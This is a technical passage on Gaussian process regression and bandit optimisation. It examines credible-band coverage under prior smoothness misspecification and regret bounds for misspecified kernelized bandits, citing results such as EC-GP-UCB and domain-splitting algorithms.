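Each coefficient behaves like the one-number example with its own $v$, so the prior's influence on any given coefficient eventually vanishes as data accumulate. But at any $n$, the prior still dominates all the coefficients beyond $N=n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$. More data increase $N$, but there are always coefficients beyond it.

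Let the true function have $\theta_i^2=i^{-1-2s}$, so that $s$ is its smoothness. About $N$ coefficients have posterior variance near $1/n$ and the rest add a comparable amount, so the total posterior variance, or spread, is of order $N/n=n^{-2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)}$. The posterior mean shrinks the coefficients beyond $N$ almost to zero. For $s<1+2\alpha$ this produces a squared bias of order $\sum_{i>N}i^{-1-2s}$, or $N^{-2s}=n^{-2s/(1+2\alpha)}$. Hence

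$$\frac{\text{squared bias}}{\text{posterior spread}}\;\approx\; n^{2(\alpha-s)/(1+2\alpha)}.$$

(For smoother functions, the slight shrinkage of the first few coefficients dominates the bias, and the ratio stops improving with $s$.)

If the prior is smoother than the truth, the ratio grows without limit as $n$ increases. With $\alpha=2$, $s=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the formula, which leaves out constants, gives 40. Summing the series exactly gives 2.9 at $n=100$, 16 at $n=10{,}000$ and 96 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$.

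The next table shows four combinations at $n=10{,}000$. The reported error is the square root of the posterior spread, and the actual error is the root-mean-square distance between the posterior mean and the truth. Coverage is for the credible ball, the set of functions around the posterior mean that holds 95 per cent of the posterior probability.

| Prior $\alpha$ | Truth $s$ | Reported error | Actual error | Coverage of the 95% ball |
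|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.102 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 95–96% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.051 | 0.041 | above 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 95–96% |

In the second and fourth rows, each $\theta_i^2$ equals its prior variance, as it does on average for a draw from the prior, so the expected squared error of each coefficient equals its posterior variance. In the third row, the function lies in the RKHS of the prior's kernel because $s>\alpha+\tfrac12$. The ball is valid in this case, but its radius is about twice what the prior with $\alpha=2$ would give.

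### A correct prior, and coverage that still dips

Cox (1993) proved in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* that coverage can fail even when the model is correctly specified and the true function is a draw from the assumed prior. The coverage of several kinds of credible region tends to be higher than the nominal level, but with prior probability 1 it falls below any given positive number infinitely often as $n$ grows.

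The coefficient model shows how this can happen. At every $n$, coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95 per cent. For a particular draw, coverage depends on whether the coefficients near $N$ are larger or smaller than usual. As $n$ grows, $N$ increases and eventually reaches a run of unusually large coefficients.

The failure of coverage in Cox's theorem could take a very long time to appear. For the credible ball with $\alpha=1$ and large $n$, a normal approximation gives coverage of 95.6 per cent for the median draw. At any given $n$, fewer than one draw in a billion has coverage below one half. Cox's theorem rules out a Bernstein–von Mises limit theorem, but for this ball it is no practical reason to distrust a correct prior. The wrong smoothness in the first row of the table is a far larger problem.

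### Limits for balls and for intervals at a point

Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, turned the comparison of bias and spread into theorems. They assume a prior of fixed smoothness $\alpha$ and a true function in the Sobolev space of order $s$, meaning that $\sum_i\theta_i^2i^{2s}$ is finite. For credible balls of any level, they prove:

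- If $\alpha<s$, coverage tends to 1, uniformly over functions with Sobolev norm at most 1.
- If $\alpha=s$, coverage tends to 1 for each fixed function. But one can choose a different function for each $n$, all with bounded norm, so that coverage tends to any chosen number below 1.
- If $\alpha>s$, coverage tends to 0 for some fixed function.

A draw from the prior has Sobolev smoothness just below $\alpha$, so it falls narrowly into the last case. Knapik and colleagues therefore interpret Cox's result as being about priors that are too smooth.

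A 95 per cent ball with coverage of 1 still has a radius of the same order of magnitude as that of a true 95 per cent confidence ball. Its coverage is 1 because, in high dimensions, the posterior puts nearly all its mass close to the surface of the ball, so an error that is smaller than expected by even a constant factor almost always falls inside.

Coverage is less extreme for intervals at a single input. The dividing line also moves from $\alpha=s$ to $\alpha=s-\tfrac12$, because a function of bounded norm can have all its roughness at that input, as with the narrow peaks in the lower bound on regret. If the prior is rougher than $\alpha=s-\tfrac12$, the coverage of a 95 per cent interval converges to a value strictly between 95 and 100 per cent, but if the prior is smoother, coverage tends to 0 for some functions.

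The RKHS of the prior is the Sobolev space of order $\alpha+\tfrac12$, which is exactly the borderline case. For each fixed function in it, the ordinary interval with multiplier 1.96 eventually has coverage of at least 95 per cent. But at every $n$, coverage is far below 95 per cent for some function of moderate norm. For large $n$, the largest possible bias at a point for functions of norm at most $B$ is $B\sigma/\sqrt{1+2\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ is the posterior standard deviation at that point. With $\alpha=1$ and $B=5$, this bias is 2.9 standard deviations, and coverage for the function that attains it is 13 per cent. This is why the bounded-norm theorems need a multiplier that grows with $B$, even though a constant 1.96 suffices in the limit for any one function. The limit theorems also don't account for an optimiser choosing its inputs in response to earlier readings, which adds a further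 difficulty.

When the bias is negligible, the variance of the posterior mean over repeated experiments is a fraction $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ of the posterior variance, so the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval tends to a limit above 95 per cent. The limit is 99.4 per cent for $\alpha=\tfrac12$, 97.6 per cent for $\alpha=\tfrac32$ and 96.8 per cent for $\alpha=\tfrac52$. The 2017 example near the start has the 97.6 per cent figure.

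In *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, Travis and Ray (2023) prove the first of these values for a Brownian-motion prior, both for the full posterior and for an approximation that takes less computation. They also simulated 90 per cent intervals for the function $|x-0.5|^s$ at its kink, 500 times per setting. The Brownian and Matérn priors both had smoothness one half.

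| Truth | Readings | Brownian prior | Matérn prior | Squared-exponential prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 1,000, evenly spaced | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| $s=0.5$ | 1,000, evenly spaced | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| $s=0.3$ | 500, random | 25% | 47% | 71% |

The squared-exponential prior has the best coverage in the last two rows, although its draws are the smoothest. Travis and Ray gave it a lengthscale that shrinks with $n$, about 0.03 for 1,000 readings, and its intervals were 30 to 60 per cent wider than those of the other priors. Shrinking the lengthscale as data accumulate makes a smooth prior behave like a rough one.

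### The mean is sturdier than the band

A prior that is too smooth harms the prediction much less than it harms the reported error. In the first row of the earlier table, the posterior mean is twice as far from the truth as it would be with the right prior. The reported error should also be twice as large, but it is half as large.

Without noise the contrast is sharper. Karvonen (2021), in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model*, considers draws from a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu_0$ and a model that assumes a larger $\nu$, with $N$ exact readings spread evenly over a cube. The error of the posterior mean shrinks like $N^{-\nu_0/d}$, the same rate as with the right kernel. The model's standard deviation shrinks like $N^{-\nu/d}$. In one dimension with $\nu_0=\tfrac32$ and $\nu=\tfrac52$, the band therefore becomes too narrow by a further factor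 of ten each time the number of readings grows tenfold. (A fitted amplitude restores the rate, which the section on estimating the kernel takes up.)

The mean keeps its rate here because it has to pass through every exact reading, so it can't smooth away the fine detail. When the readings are noisy, the mean can smooth that detail away. Knapik and colleagues find that the posterior then still converges to the truth, at the rate $n^{-\min(\alpha,s)/(1+2\alpha)}$. For $\alpha=2$ and $s=1$ this is $n^{-1/5}$, slower than the $n^{-1/3}$ of the matching prior.

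*Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means with Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) proves error bounds for the mean when the noise model is wrong as well as the smoothness, for example because the noise has heavy tails or varies with the input. The bounds depend on the largest gap between readings, the smallest distance between two readings, and the ratio of the two. That ratio stays bounded for evenly spread designs but not for GP-UCB, which samples densely near the maximum and sparsely elsewhere. The rates for even designs therefore do not carry over directly to GP-UCB.

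Neiswanger and Ramdas plot a band computed from a wrong prior that is too narrow after 3 readings and still too narrow after 60. They attribute this to the failure of Bernstein–von Mises and write that the posterior never converges to the truth. Sixty readings cannot establish that, and in the coefficient model the posterior does converge while its band fails, so the plot is more useful as evidence about the band. *Kernel Model Validation* (2025), which fits a squared-exponential kernel to a draw from a Matérn-3/2 process, similarly concludes that a careless choice of kernel may be good enough if only the mean matters, but not for measuring uncertainty.

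*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) proposes correcting the reported variance with a calibration ratio. In simulations, the corrected variance generally did better than four alternatives, by a margin that grew with the error in smoothness, but it could overcorrect when the kernel was right. Rivera also concludes that the excess prediction error tends to a positive constant when the assumed and true priors are not equivalent. That does not happen in the coefficient model, where the total error tends to zero even with the wrong smoothness.

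### Why no band can adapt to every smoothness

A rough prior gives valid but wide bands. Ideally, the width would adapt to the data, so that the band is wide for rough functions and narrow for smooth ones. Szabó and colleagues credit Low (1997) with showing that this is impossible in general, because a rough function can differ from a smooth one by a bump too small to detect.

Suppose the band must be valid for every function of smoothness at least $s$. Such a function may have a bump of width $h$ and height about $h^s$ at the input of interest. The bump can be detected only if $n$ times its squared size, $n h^{2s+1}$, is well above 1. Data from a perfectly smooth function therefore look practically the same if we add a bump of width $n^{-1/(1+2s)}$, which has height $n^{-s/(1+2s)}$. An interval that is narrower than this height on the smooth function will also be narrow when the bump is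 there, and will miss the true value. For $s=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and all constants equal to 1, the bump is 0.046 high, so the interval must be about that wide to allow for it, even though a very smooth function could be estimated to within about 0.01.

Credible and confidence balls can adapt a little more, because they measure error over the whole domain. Noise makes the total squared size of $K$ coefficients fluctuate by about $\sqrt K/n$, so a signal of smaller squared size spread over them can't be detected. If the function has smoothness $s$, such a signal can have squared size up to $K^{-2s}$. These two limits are equal at $K=n^{2/(4s+1)}$, so a difference of size $n^{-2s/(4s+1)}$ can go undetected. That is the best estimation rate for functions of smoothness $2s$, so a ball can adapt to smoothness between $s$ and $2s$ but no further. This adaptation also requires knowing $s$ and a bound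 on the function's size in advance.

### The condition that restores coverage

Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, study credible balls when the user estimates $\alpha$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, as many practitioners do with kernel parameters. They construct a function for which the ball's coverage tends to 0 along a sequence of sample sizes, even if the user widens the ball by a slowly growing factor.

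The function has long runs of zero coefficients. For $s=1$ and $n=10^6$, it might have $\theta_i=0$ for $i$ from 10 to 99 and resume its usual size at $i=100$, where each coefficient is only as large as the noise. The coefficients visible above the noise look like those of a very smooth function, so the estimate of $\alpha$ is too high and the ball is too small.

Their remedy is an assumption that excludes such functions. Write $S(a,b)$ for the sum of the squared coefficients from $i=a$ to $i=b$. A function satisfies the polished tail condition if, for some constants $L_0$, $N_0$ and $\rho\ge2$,

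$$S(N,\infty)\le L_0\,S(N,\rho N)\quad\text{for every }N\ge N_0.$$

The whole tail beyond $N$ may then be at most $L_0$ times as large as its first block, so information about that block limits the size of the rest. For functions that satisfy this condition with given constants, the ball with fitted $\alpha$, widened by a suitable constant factor, has coverage tending to 1. Its radius is still of the best possible order for the function's smoothness, provided that smoothness lies in the range searched for $\alpha$. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* extends the idea to a more general condition.

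Almost every draw from any of these priors satisfies the assumption from some $N_0$ onwards, so a user who believes in one of the priors has already accepted it. Considering only functions that satisfy it makes estimation hardly any easier, which suggests that it does not exclude all the difficult cases. However, no data set can confirm the assumption, because it concerns coefficients obscured by noise. The widening factor also depends on $L_0$, which nobody can determine from the data either.

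### The squared-exponential kernel fails for ordinary functions

For the priors above, fitting the smoothness misleads the user only when the function is unusual. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, show that coverage is much worse for the squared-exponential kernel. They model the kernel with prior variances $a^{-1}e^{-i/a}$, where a larger $a$ corresponds to a shorter lengthscale, and estimate $a$ by marginal likelihood. Coverage then tends to 0 for every self-similar function, meaning one whose coefficients all stay within constant factors of $i^{-s-1/2}$. These are among the best-behaved functions in the polished-tail class. Preventing this requires widening the ball by a factor that grows at least like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

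The logarithm comes from the exponential decay. The prior outweighs the data beyond roughly coefficient $I=a\log(n/a)$, and Hadji and Szabó prove that the fitted $a$ is small enough to keep $I^{1+2s}$ at most of order $n/\log n$. The posterior spread is about $I/n$ and the squared bias is about $I^{-2s}$, so the ratio of squared bias to spread is about $n/I^{1+2s}$, which is at least of order $\log n$. The fitted kernel is always somewhat too smooth, and the mismatch slowly worsens as data accumulate.

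They propose two repairs, multiplying either the ball's radius or the fitted $a$ by $\log n$. Each is proven to give coverage if the user also widens the ball by a large enough constant. For functions with exponentially decaying coefficients, which suit this prior, the constant alone is enough.

Their regression experiment tested 95 per cent intervals, without the extra constant, for a function with $s=1$ over 100 repetitions. These are the results at the function's maximum.

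| Method | Coverage, $n=100$ | Coverage, $n=1{,}000$ | Average width, $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted kernel | 1% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Interval widened by $\log n$ | 96% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fitted $a$ multiplied by $\log n$ | 35% | 50% | 0.43 |

Hadji and Szabó prefer the last method because its intervals are much narrower than those of the second. At two other inputs, its coverage was 97 to 99 per cent in almost every setting, while that of the unmodified method ranged from 57 to 98 per cent. But at the maximum, where a smooth fit cuts off the peak, the preferred method's intervals miss the true value at least 45 per cent of the time. This is a problem for optimisation, which relies on the upper edge of the band being right at that input.

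## The cost in regret when the objective is only close to the assumed class

A function outside the RKHS of the assumed kernel has no finite norm, so no choice of $B$ covers it. It may still be close to a function inside the space. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, turn this closeness into an assumption. The objective $f$ may have any norm or none, but there is some function $g$ with

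$$\|g\|_k\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad |f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in D.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the misspecification level, and setting $\varepsilon=0$ recovers the bounded-norm assumption. The condition limits only the size of the difference $m=f-g$, which may be discontinuous. Regret on $f$ and regret on $g$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon T$, so the proofs can use $g$ in place of $f$.

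### How far the difference can move the posterior mean

Each reading is $y_i=g(x_i)+m(x_i)+\eta_i$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings, with the weights $w(x)=(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k_t(x)$. Let $\mu_t^g$ be the mean that readings of $g$ with the same noise would have given. Then

$$|\mu_t(x)-\mu_t^g(x)|=\Bigl|\sum_{i\le t}w_i(x)\,m(x_i)\Bigr|\le\sqrt{\sum_{i\le t}w_i(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\le t}m(x_i)^2}\le\frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\sigma_\eta}\,\varepsilon\sqrt t.$$

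The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last uses the bound $\sigma_t(x)/\sigma_\eta$ on the norm of the weights from the proof for bounded-norm functions. The argument involves no probability, so it holds however the algorithm chose its inputs.

The ordinary band around $\mu_t^g$ contains $g$ with high probability, so a wider band around the computed mean does too:

$$|g(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\Bigl(\beta_t+\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sigma_\eta}\Bigr)\sigma_t(x).$$

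EC-GP-UCB, the "enlarged confidence" version of GP-UCB, evaluates the point where the upper edge of this band is highest. The extra width depends on where the readings are. If all $t$ readings are at $x$, then $\sigma_t(x)$ is about $\sigma_\eta/\sqrt t$ and the extra half-width is about $\varepsilon$, as it should be. Far from the data, with amplitude 1, $\sigma_t(x)$ stays near 1 and the extra half-width is about $\varepsilon\sqrt t/\sigma_\eta$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and unit noise, that half-width is about 1 after 10,000 rounds and 10 after a million, so the algorithm keeps returning to regions it has sampled little.

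### The regret bound and its unavoidable part

Adding up the widths as in the proof of Theorem 1 gives, for amplitude 1,

$$R_T\le2\beta_T\sqrt{(1+2\sigma_\eta^2)\,T\gamma_T}+2\varepsilon T\sqrt{(2+\sigma_\eta^{-2})\,\gamma_T}+2\varepsilon T.$$

The first term is the usual bound for a function of norm at most $B$. The second grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound on average regret no longer tends to zero. With unit noise and $\gamma_T=10$, the second and third terms add $13\varepsilon$ per round to this bound.

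Regret of order $\varepsilon T$ is unavoidable, even when $g$ is the zero function. Bogunovic and Krause show this with a function $f$ that is zero everywhere except at one unknown point, where it equals $\varepsilon$. On a continuous domain, an algorithm that does not know the point will almost surely never sample it, so all its readings come from the zero function and its regret is $\varepsilon T$. This lower bound is below the upper bound by a factor of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, a gap discussed below.

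### When $\varepsilon$ is unknown

Users rarely know $\varepsilon$. If they run plain GP-UCB, the regret proof breaks at one step. Replacing the unknown maximiser $x^*$ with the chosen point $x_t$ works only for the band whose upper edge the algorithm actually maximises. For plain GP-UCB, the bound on the regret of round $t$ keeps an extra term

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sigma_\eta}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x^*).$$

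The sum of the posterior standard deviations at the chosen points is bounded, because each reading uses up some of the available information. The sum at $x^*$ has no such bound, since GP-UCB may never sample nearby. If the standard deviation at $x^*$ stays near 1, the extra terms add up to about $\tfrac23\varepsilon T^{3/2}/\sigma_\eta$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, unit noise and $B=1$, their average per round reaches 2, the largest possible regret per round for $g$, after 90,000 rounds. This is a gap in the proof, not an example in which GP-UCB fails, although Bogunovic and Krause describe it as showing the failure of standard UCB approaches.

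Their second algorithm, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, avoids the problem by reducing the uncertainty everywhere that the maximiser could still be. It is a batch elimination method like those for functions of bounded norm, with episodes that start at one reading and double in length. In each episode, it starts again from the prior and picks $m$ inputs one by one where the posterior variance is largest. After the readings, it eliminates inputs with the ordinary band, using the multiplier for $\varepsilon=0$.

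The value of $\varepsilon$ does not appear in any step. It is needed only in the proof. Each input in an episode had the largest standard deviation at its turn, and standard deviations only fall as readings accumulate. After $m$ readings, the largest remaining one is therefore no greater than the average over the episode, which is at most $\sqrt{(1+2\sigma_\eta^2)\gamma_m/m}$. Putting this into the bound on the shift of the mean cancels the factor $\sqrt m$:

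$$|\mu_m(x)-\mu_m^g(x)|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{(2+\sigma_\eta^{-2})\,\gamma_m}\quad\text{for every remaining }x.$$

Let $\Delta_m$ be the right-hand side. The band may be wrong by $\Delta_m$, so the algorithm may eliminate the best input, but only if it keeps another input whose value under $g$ is within $2\Delta_m$ of the best. There are about $\log_2T$ episodes, so these losses add only a logarithmic factor, and the regret is of the same order as for EC-GP-UCB.

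The logarithm can still be significant. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, unit noise and $\gamma_m=10$, one elimination can lose up to 0.11. A million rounds include 19 eliminations, and if each lost that much, the total would exceed the range of a function with norm 1. This is very pessimistic, since the information gain is smaller in the early episodes and every elimination is unlikely to go badly.

Camilleri, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2021), in *High-Dimensional Experimental Design and Kernel Bandits*, obtained the same penalty at about the same time for a finite set of inputs. Their algorithm also eliminates inputs in phases without knowing $\varepsilon$. In each phase it computes an optimal probability distribution over the remaining inputs, samples from it, and estimates each value with a mean estimator that tolerates outliers, so the noise needs only bounded variance. Because the inputs sampled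 in a phase do not depend on that phase's readings, their bound for $\varepsilon=0$ is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms, without the extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ in the bound of Bogunovic and Krause. However, every phase requires an optimisation over the whole set, whereas uncertainty sampling needs only the posterior variance.

Elimination requires a fixed set of inputs. If the available inputs change at random from round to round, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for $\varepsilon$, halving the guess each time. A supervising algorithm divides the rounds among the copies and drops any copy whose reward falls below what its regret bound allows. For a million rounds and $\gamma_T=10$, this takes eight copies.

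### Where the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ comes from

The elimination algorithms descend from work on linear bandits, in which the objective is approximately a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*, proved a regret bound for this problem of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log(T|D|)}+\varepsilon T\sqrt d\,\log T,$$

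again without knowledge of $\varepsilon$. The linear kernel has $\gamma_T$ of order $d\log T$, so $\sqrt d$ here plays the part of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

They also show that the factor $\sqrt d$ is necessary in the worst case, by adapting an argument of Du and colleagues. A high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular unit vectors. With about 11,000 features, each of a million inputs can have its own unit vector, with any two having an inner product of at most 0.1 in absolute value. Suppose the objective is 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. The linear function whose weights are that input's vector matches the objective to within 0.1, so $\varepsilon=0.1$. But a reading at any other input returns zero, so finding the special input takes half a million readings on average, even without noise.

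An algorithm that accepts an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ needs far fewer readings. With 100 features and no noise, 627 well-chosen readings are enough to find an input within about $30\varepsilon$ of the best, however many inputs there are. The factor of $\sqrt d$ arises because the estimate must be accurate at every input. Lattimore and colleagues note that in ordinary regression, which averages the squared error over the same distribution that produced the data, the error term is $\varepsilon^2$ without a factor of $d$.

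Kernel problems include linear ones, so no algorithm can remove $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ for every kernel. For the usual kernels, though, the Cauchy–Schwarz step can be very wasteful. The largest shift of the mean that a difference of size $\varepsilon$ can cause, when the inputs are distinct, is exactly

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i\le t}|w_i(x)|.$$

For the exponential kernel ($\nu=1/2$) in one dimension, the weights are never negative and add up to at most 1, wherever the readings are, so the shift is at most $\varepsilon$. With lengthscale 0.2, unit noise and 10,000 evenly spaced readings on the unit interval, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the shift at the midpoint is $12.6\,\varepsilon$.

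### The Lebesgue constant

Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, study when this kind of saving is possible. They begin with readings at inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, rather than chosen by an algorithm. With many readings, the posterior mean acts approximately as a smoothing operator that multiplies the $i$-th coefficient of a function by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the kernel's $i$-th eigenvalue and $\tau$ is the assumed noise variance divided by the number of readings. The operator's Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$ is the largest factor by which it can increase a function's maximum absolute value, and it is the counterpart of the sum of absolute weights. Misspecification adds an error of at most about $(\Lambda+1)\varepsilon$ to the posterior mean.

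If the eigenfunctions never exceed 1 in size, $\Lambda$ is at most the square root of the effective dimension $\sum_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$. This is the generic penalty again. Maran and Szepesvári improve it to order $\log(1/\tau)$ for small $\tau$, in one dimension, under two conditions:

- The eigenvalues decrease in the order of the eigenfunctions.
- For every input $x$, the average over inputs $x'$ of $\bigl|\sum_{j\le i}\phi_j(x)\phi_j(x')\bigr|$ grows no faster than $\log i$.

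Sines and cosines satisfy the second condition by a classical estimate. They are the eigenfunctions of a periodic stationary kernel when the inputs are spread uniformly over one period. An ordinary Matérn kernel is also stationary, but restricting it to a bounded interval changes the eigenfunctions, so the estimate no longer applies and the theorem does not automatically cover such kernels. Their Lebesgue constants can still be small. For the exponential kernel, a bound of 1 follows from the positive weights.

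Maran and Szepesvári suggest replacing the kernel with a periodic version, the sum of its copies shifted by multiples of the period. If the period is long compared with the lengthscale, the new kernel is almost the same as the old one on the original interval. However, the Fourier argument needs readings spread over a whole period. If the period equals the interval's length, the two ends become neighbours under the kernel, and if the period is longer, the readings have to extend beyond the interval. For products of periodic one-dimensional kernels in $d$ dimensions, the logarithm appears to the power $2d-1$.

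### Splitting the domain

An optimiser concentrates its readings, so results for a fixed input distribution do not apply to it. Maran and Szepesvári therefore adapt Janz and colleagues' algorithm, which divides the domain into cubes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. It evaluates the point where the uncertainty band has the highest upper edge across all the cubes. With a Matérn kernel, the algorithm splits a cube of side $\rho$ into $2^d$ smaller cubes once the cube contains $\rho^{-2\nu}$ readings. It widens the band in each cube as EC-GP-UCB does, but computes the extra width using the number of readings in that cube instead of the total.

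Within such a cube, a function from the Matérn RKHS differs from a polynomial of low degree by an amount of order $\rho^\nu$. Averaging $\rho^{-2\nu}$ noisy readings gives an accuracy of the same order. The data in one cube can therefore determine little more than the few coefficients of the polynomial, and the cube's information gain grows only logarithmically. The factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ becomes a logarithm in every cube, and the total regret is of order

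$$\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\varepsilon T$$

up to logarithms. The first term is also the best possible rate for Matérn kernels. For $\nu=5/2$, two dimensions and a million rounds, the smallest cubes have a side of about 0.14, which is the width of the hidden peak in the lower bound for bounded-norm functions.

The theorem assumes that, on a cube of side $\rho$, the $i$-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times $\rho^\alpha i^{-s}$, and that the eigenfunctions are bounded by the same constant on cubes of every size. Maran and Szepesvári state that Matérn kernels satisfy both conditions with $\alpha=2\nu$ and $s=(2\nu+d)/d$. As written, the conditions cannot both hold on small cubes. Together they would make the prior variance $k(x,x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)^2$ shrink like $\rho^{2\nu}$, but it equals the squared amplitude on every cube. The few largest eigenvalues, which belong to nearly polynomial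 functions, break the eigenvalue bound. Each adds only a logarithmic amount to the information gain, so the rate should still hold if the condition excludes them.

The algorithm needs $\varepsilon$ and $B$ as inputs, so it lacks the main advantage of Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling. No algorithm described here achieves the smaller penalty for a Matérn kernel when $\varepsilon$ is unknown.

### Trading $B$ against $\varepsilon$

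The misspecification level is not a property of the objective alone. Functions in the RKHS of a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel can approximate any continuous objective on a closed and bounded domain, so, as Bogunovic and Krause point out, a large enough $B$ allows any $\varepsilon>0$. The user can choose any point on the curve that relates the two, and the regret bound, of order

$$B\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\gamma_T\sqrt T+\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T},$$

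charges for both.

The steepness of the curve depends on the kernel and the objective. The earlier bump with lengthscale 0.2 lies outside the squared-exponential RKHS of lengthscale 0.5, but removing all its frequencies above some limit gives a function inside the space. The table shows the norm of this function for three values of $\varepsilon$. Next to it, the table shows the approximate norm needed for a typical draw from a Matérn prior with $\nu=5/2$ and lengthscale 0.2 on the unit interval, measured with that prior's own kernel.

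| $\varepsilon$ | Bump, squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 0.5 | Matérn-5/2 draw, correct kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 15,000 | 8 |

Both objectives have infinite norm, but we can infer little from that about how large a norm a close approximation needs. Another approximation to the bump might have a smaller norm than the one in the table. With $B=200$, the half-width of the band at an input exceeds the height of the bump until the algorithm has taken about 40,000 readings there with unit noise. Replacing the kernel is a much better remedy than raising $B$.

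A richer model can also fail to help, because the factor that amplifies $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon$ falls. For linear models that use polynomials with $n$ coefficients, this factor rises like $\sqrt n$. Maran and Szepesvári argue that if $\varepsilon$ falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, a standard elimination algorithm has constant regret per round however large $n$ is. Their example, $f(x)=1-\sqrt x$ on the unit interval, does not meet this condition, because its error falls like $1/n$. The function $1-x^{1/4}$ does, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, although simple methods that divide the interval into small pieces can optimise it. It is an open question whether every algorithm with the usual guarantee for linear models can fail in this way.

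Takemori and Sato (2020), in *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits*, make the same trade to save computation. Their target function lies in the RKHS, but they replace the kernel with a finite set of basis functions, chosen so that $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt T$. The penalty $\varepsilon T$ is then of order $\sqrt T$ before amplification. For a Matérn kernel the number of basis functions is of order $T^{d/(2\nu)}$, which is about 16, up to constants, for $\nu=5/2$, one dimension and a million rounds.

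### A draw from a Matérn prior

The Matérn column of the table follows from expanding a draw in the kernel's eigenfunctions. The first $n$ terms form a function with an RKHS norm close to $\sqrt n$. The variance of the remaining terms is the sum of their eigenvalues, which decay like $i^{-(2\nu+d)/d}$, so the typical truncation error is of order $n^{-\nu/d}$. The largest error over the domain is greater by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

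Interpolation gives the same rates without eigenfunctions. The smallest-norm function through the draw's values at $n$ inputs also has a norm close to $\sqrt n$. Its error at any point is Gaussian, with the posterior standard deviation that $n$ exact readings would leave. Takemori and Sato cite a classical bound on this standard deviation, of order $h^\nu$, where $h$ is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest reading. For evenly spread inputs $h$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$. Eliminating $n$ gives

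$$B\approx\varepsilon^{-d/(2\nu)}.$$

For $\nu=5/2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 2.5 in one dimension, 6.3 in two and 100 in five, up to constants. In the table's example, the constants about double the one-dimensional figure. In five dimensions no RKHS contains the draws, but a finite $B$ exists for every $\varepsilon$.

The regret bound is smallest when its terms balance. For a Matérn draw, they balance at $\varepsilon\approx T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$, where $B$ is about $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ and all three terms are of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. The ordinary GP-UCB bound for a fixed function of bounded norm has the same order, so extending it to draws does not increase the exponent of $T$. In one dimension with $\nu=5/2$ and a million rounds, the terms balance at $\varepsilon\approx0.003$ and $B\approx3$. The next table compares the exponents of $T$, ignoring logarithms, with those from the theorems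 that assume a draw from the start.

| Guarantee for a Matérn-5/2 draw | $d=1$ | $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, analysed for draws, latest result | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GP-UCB, analysed for draws, with $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Domain splitting, with the best $B$ and $\varepsilon$ | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| EC-GP-UCB, with the best $B$ and $\varepsilon$ | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The bounds in the last two rows have worse exponents but give a stronger probabilistic guarantee. They hold for each draw that has a suitable approximation, with probability over the noise alone, while the bounds in the first two rows average over the prior.

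The same calculation shows what happens when the kernel is too smooth. Let the draw have smoothness $\nu_0<\nu$, and suppose that the two kernels share their eigenfunctions. The error after $n$ terms is then of order $n^{-\nu_0/d}$, while the squared norm grows like $n^{1+2(\nu-\nu_0)/d}$, so

$$B\approx\varepsilon^{-(d+2\nu-2\nu_0)/(2\nu_0)}.$$

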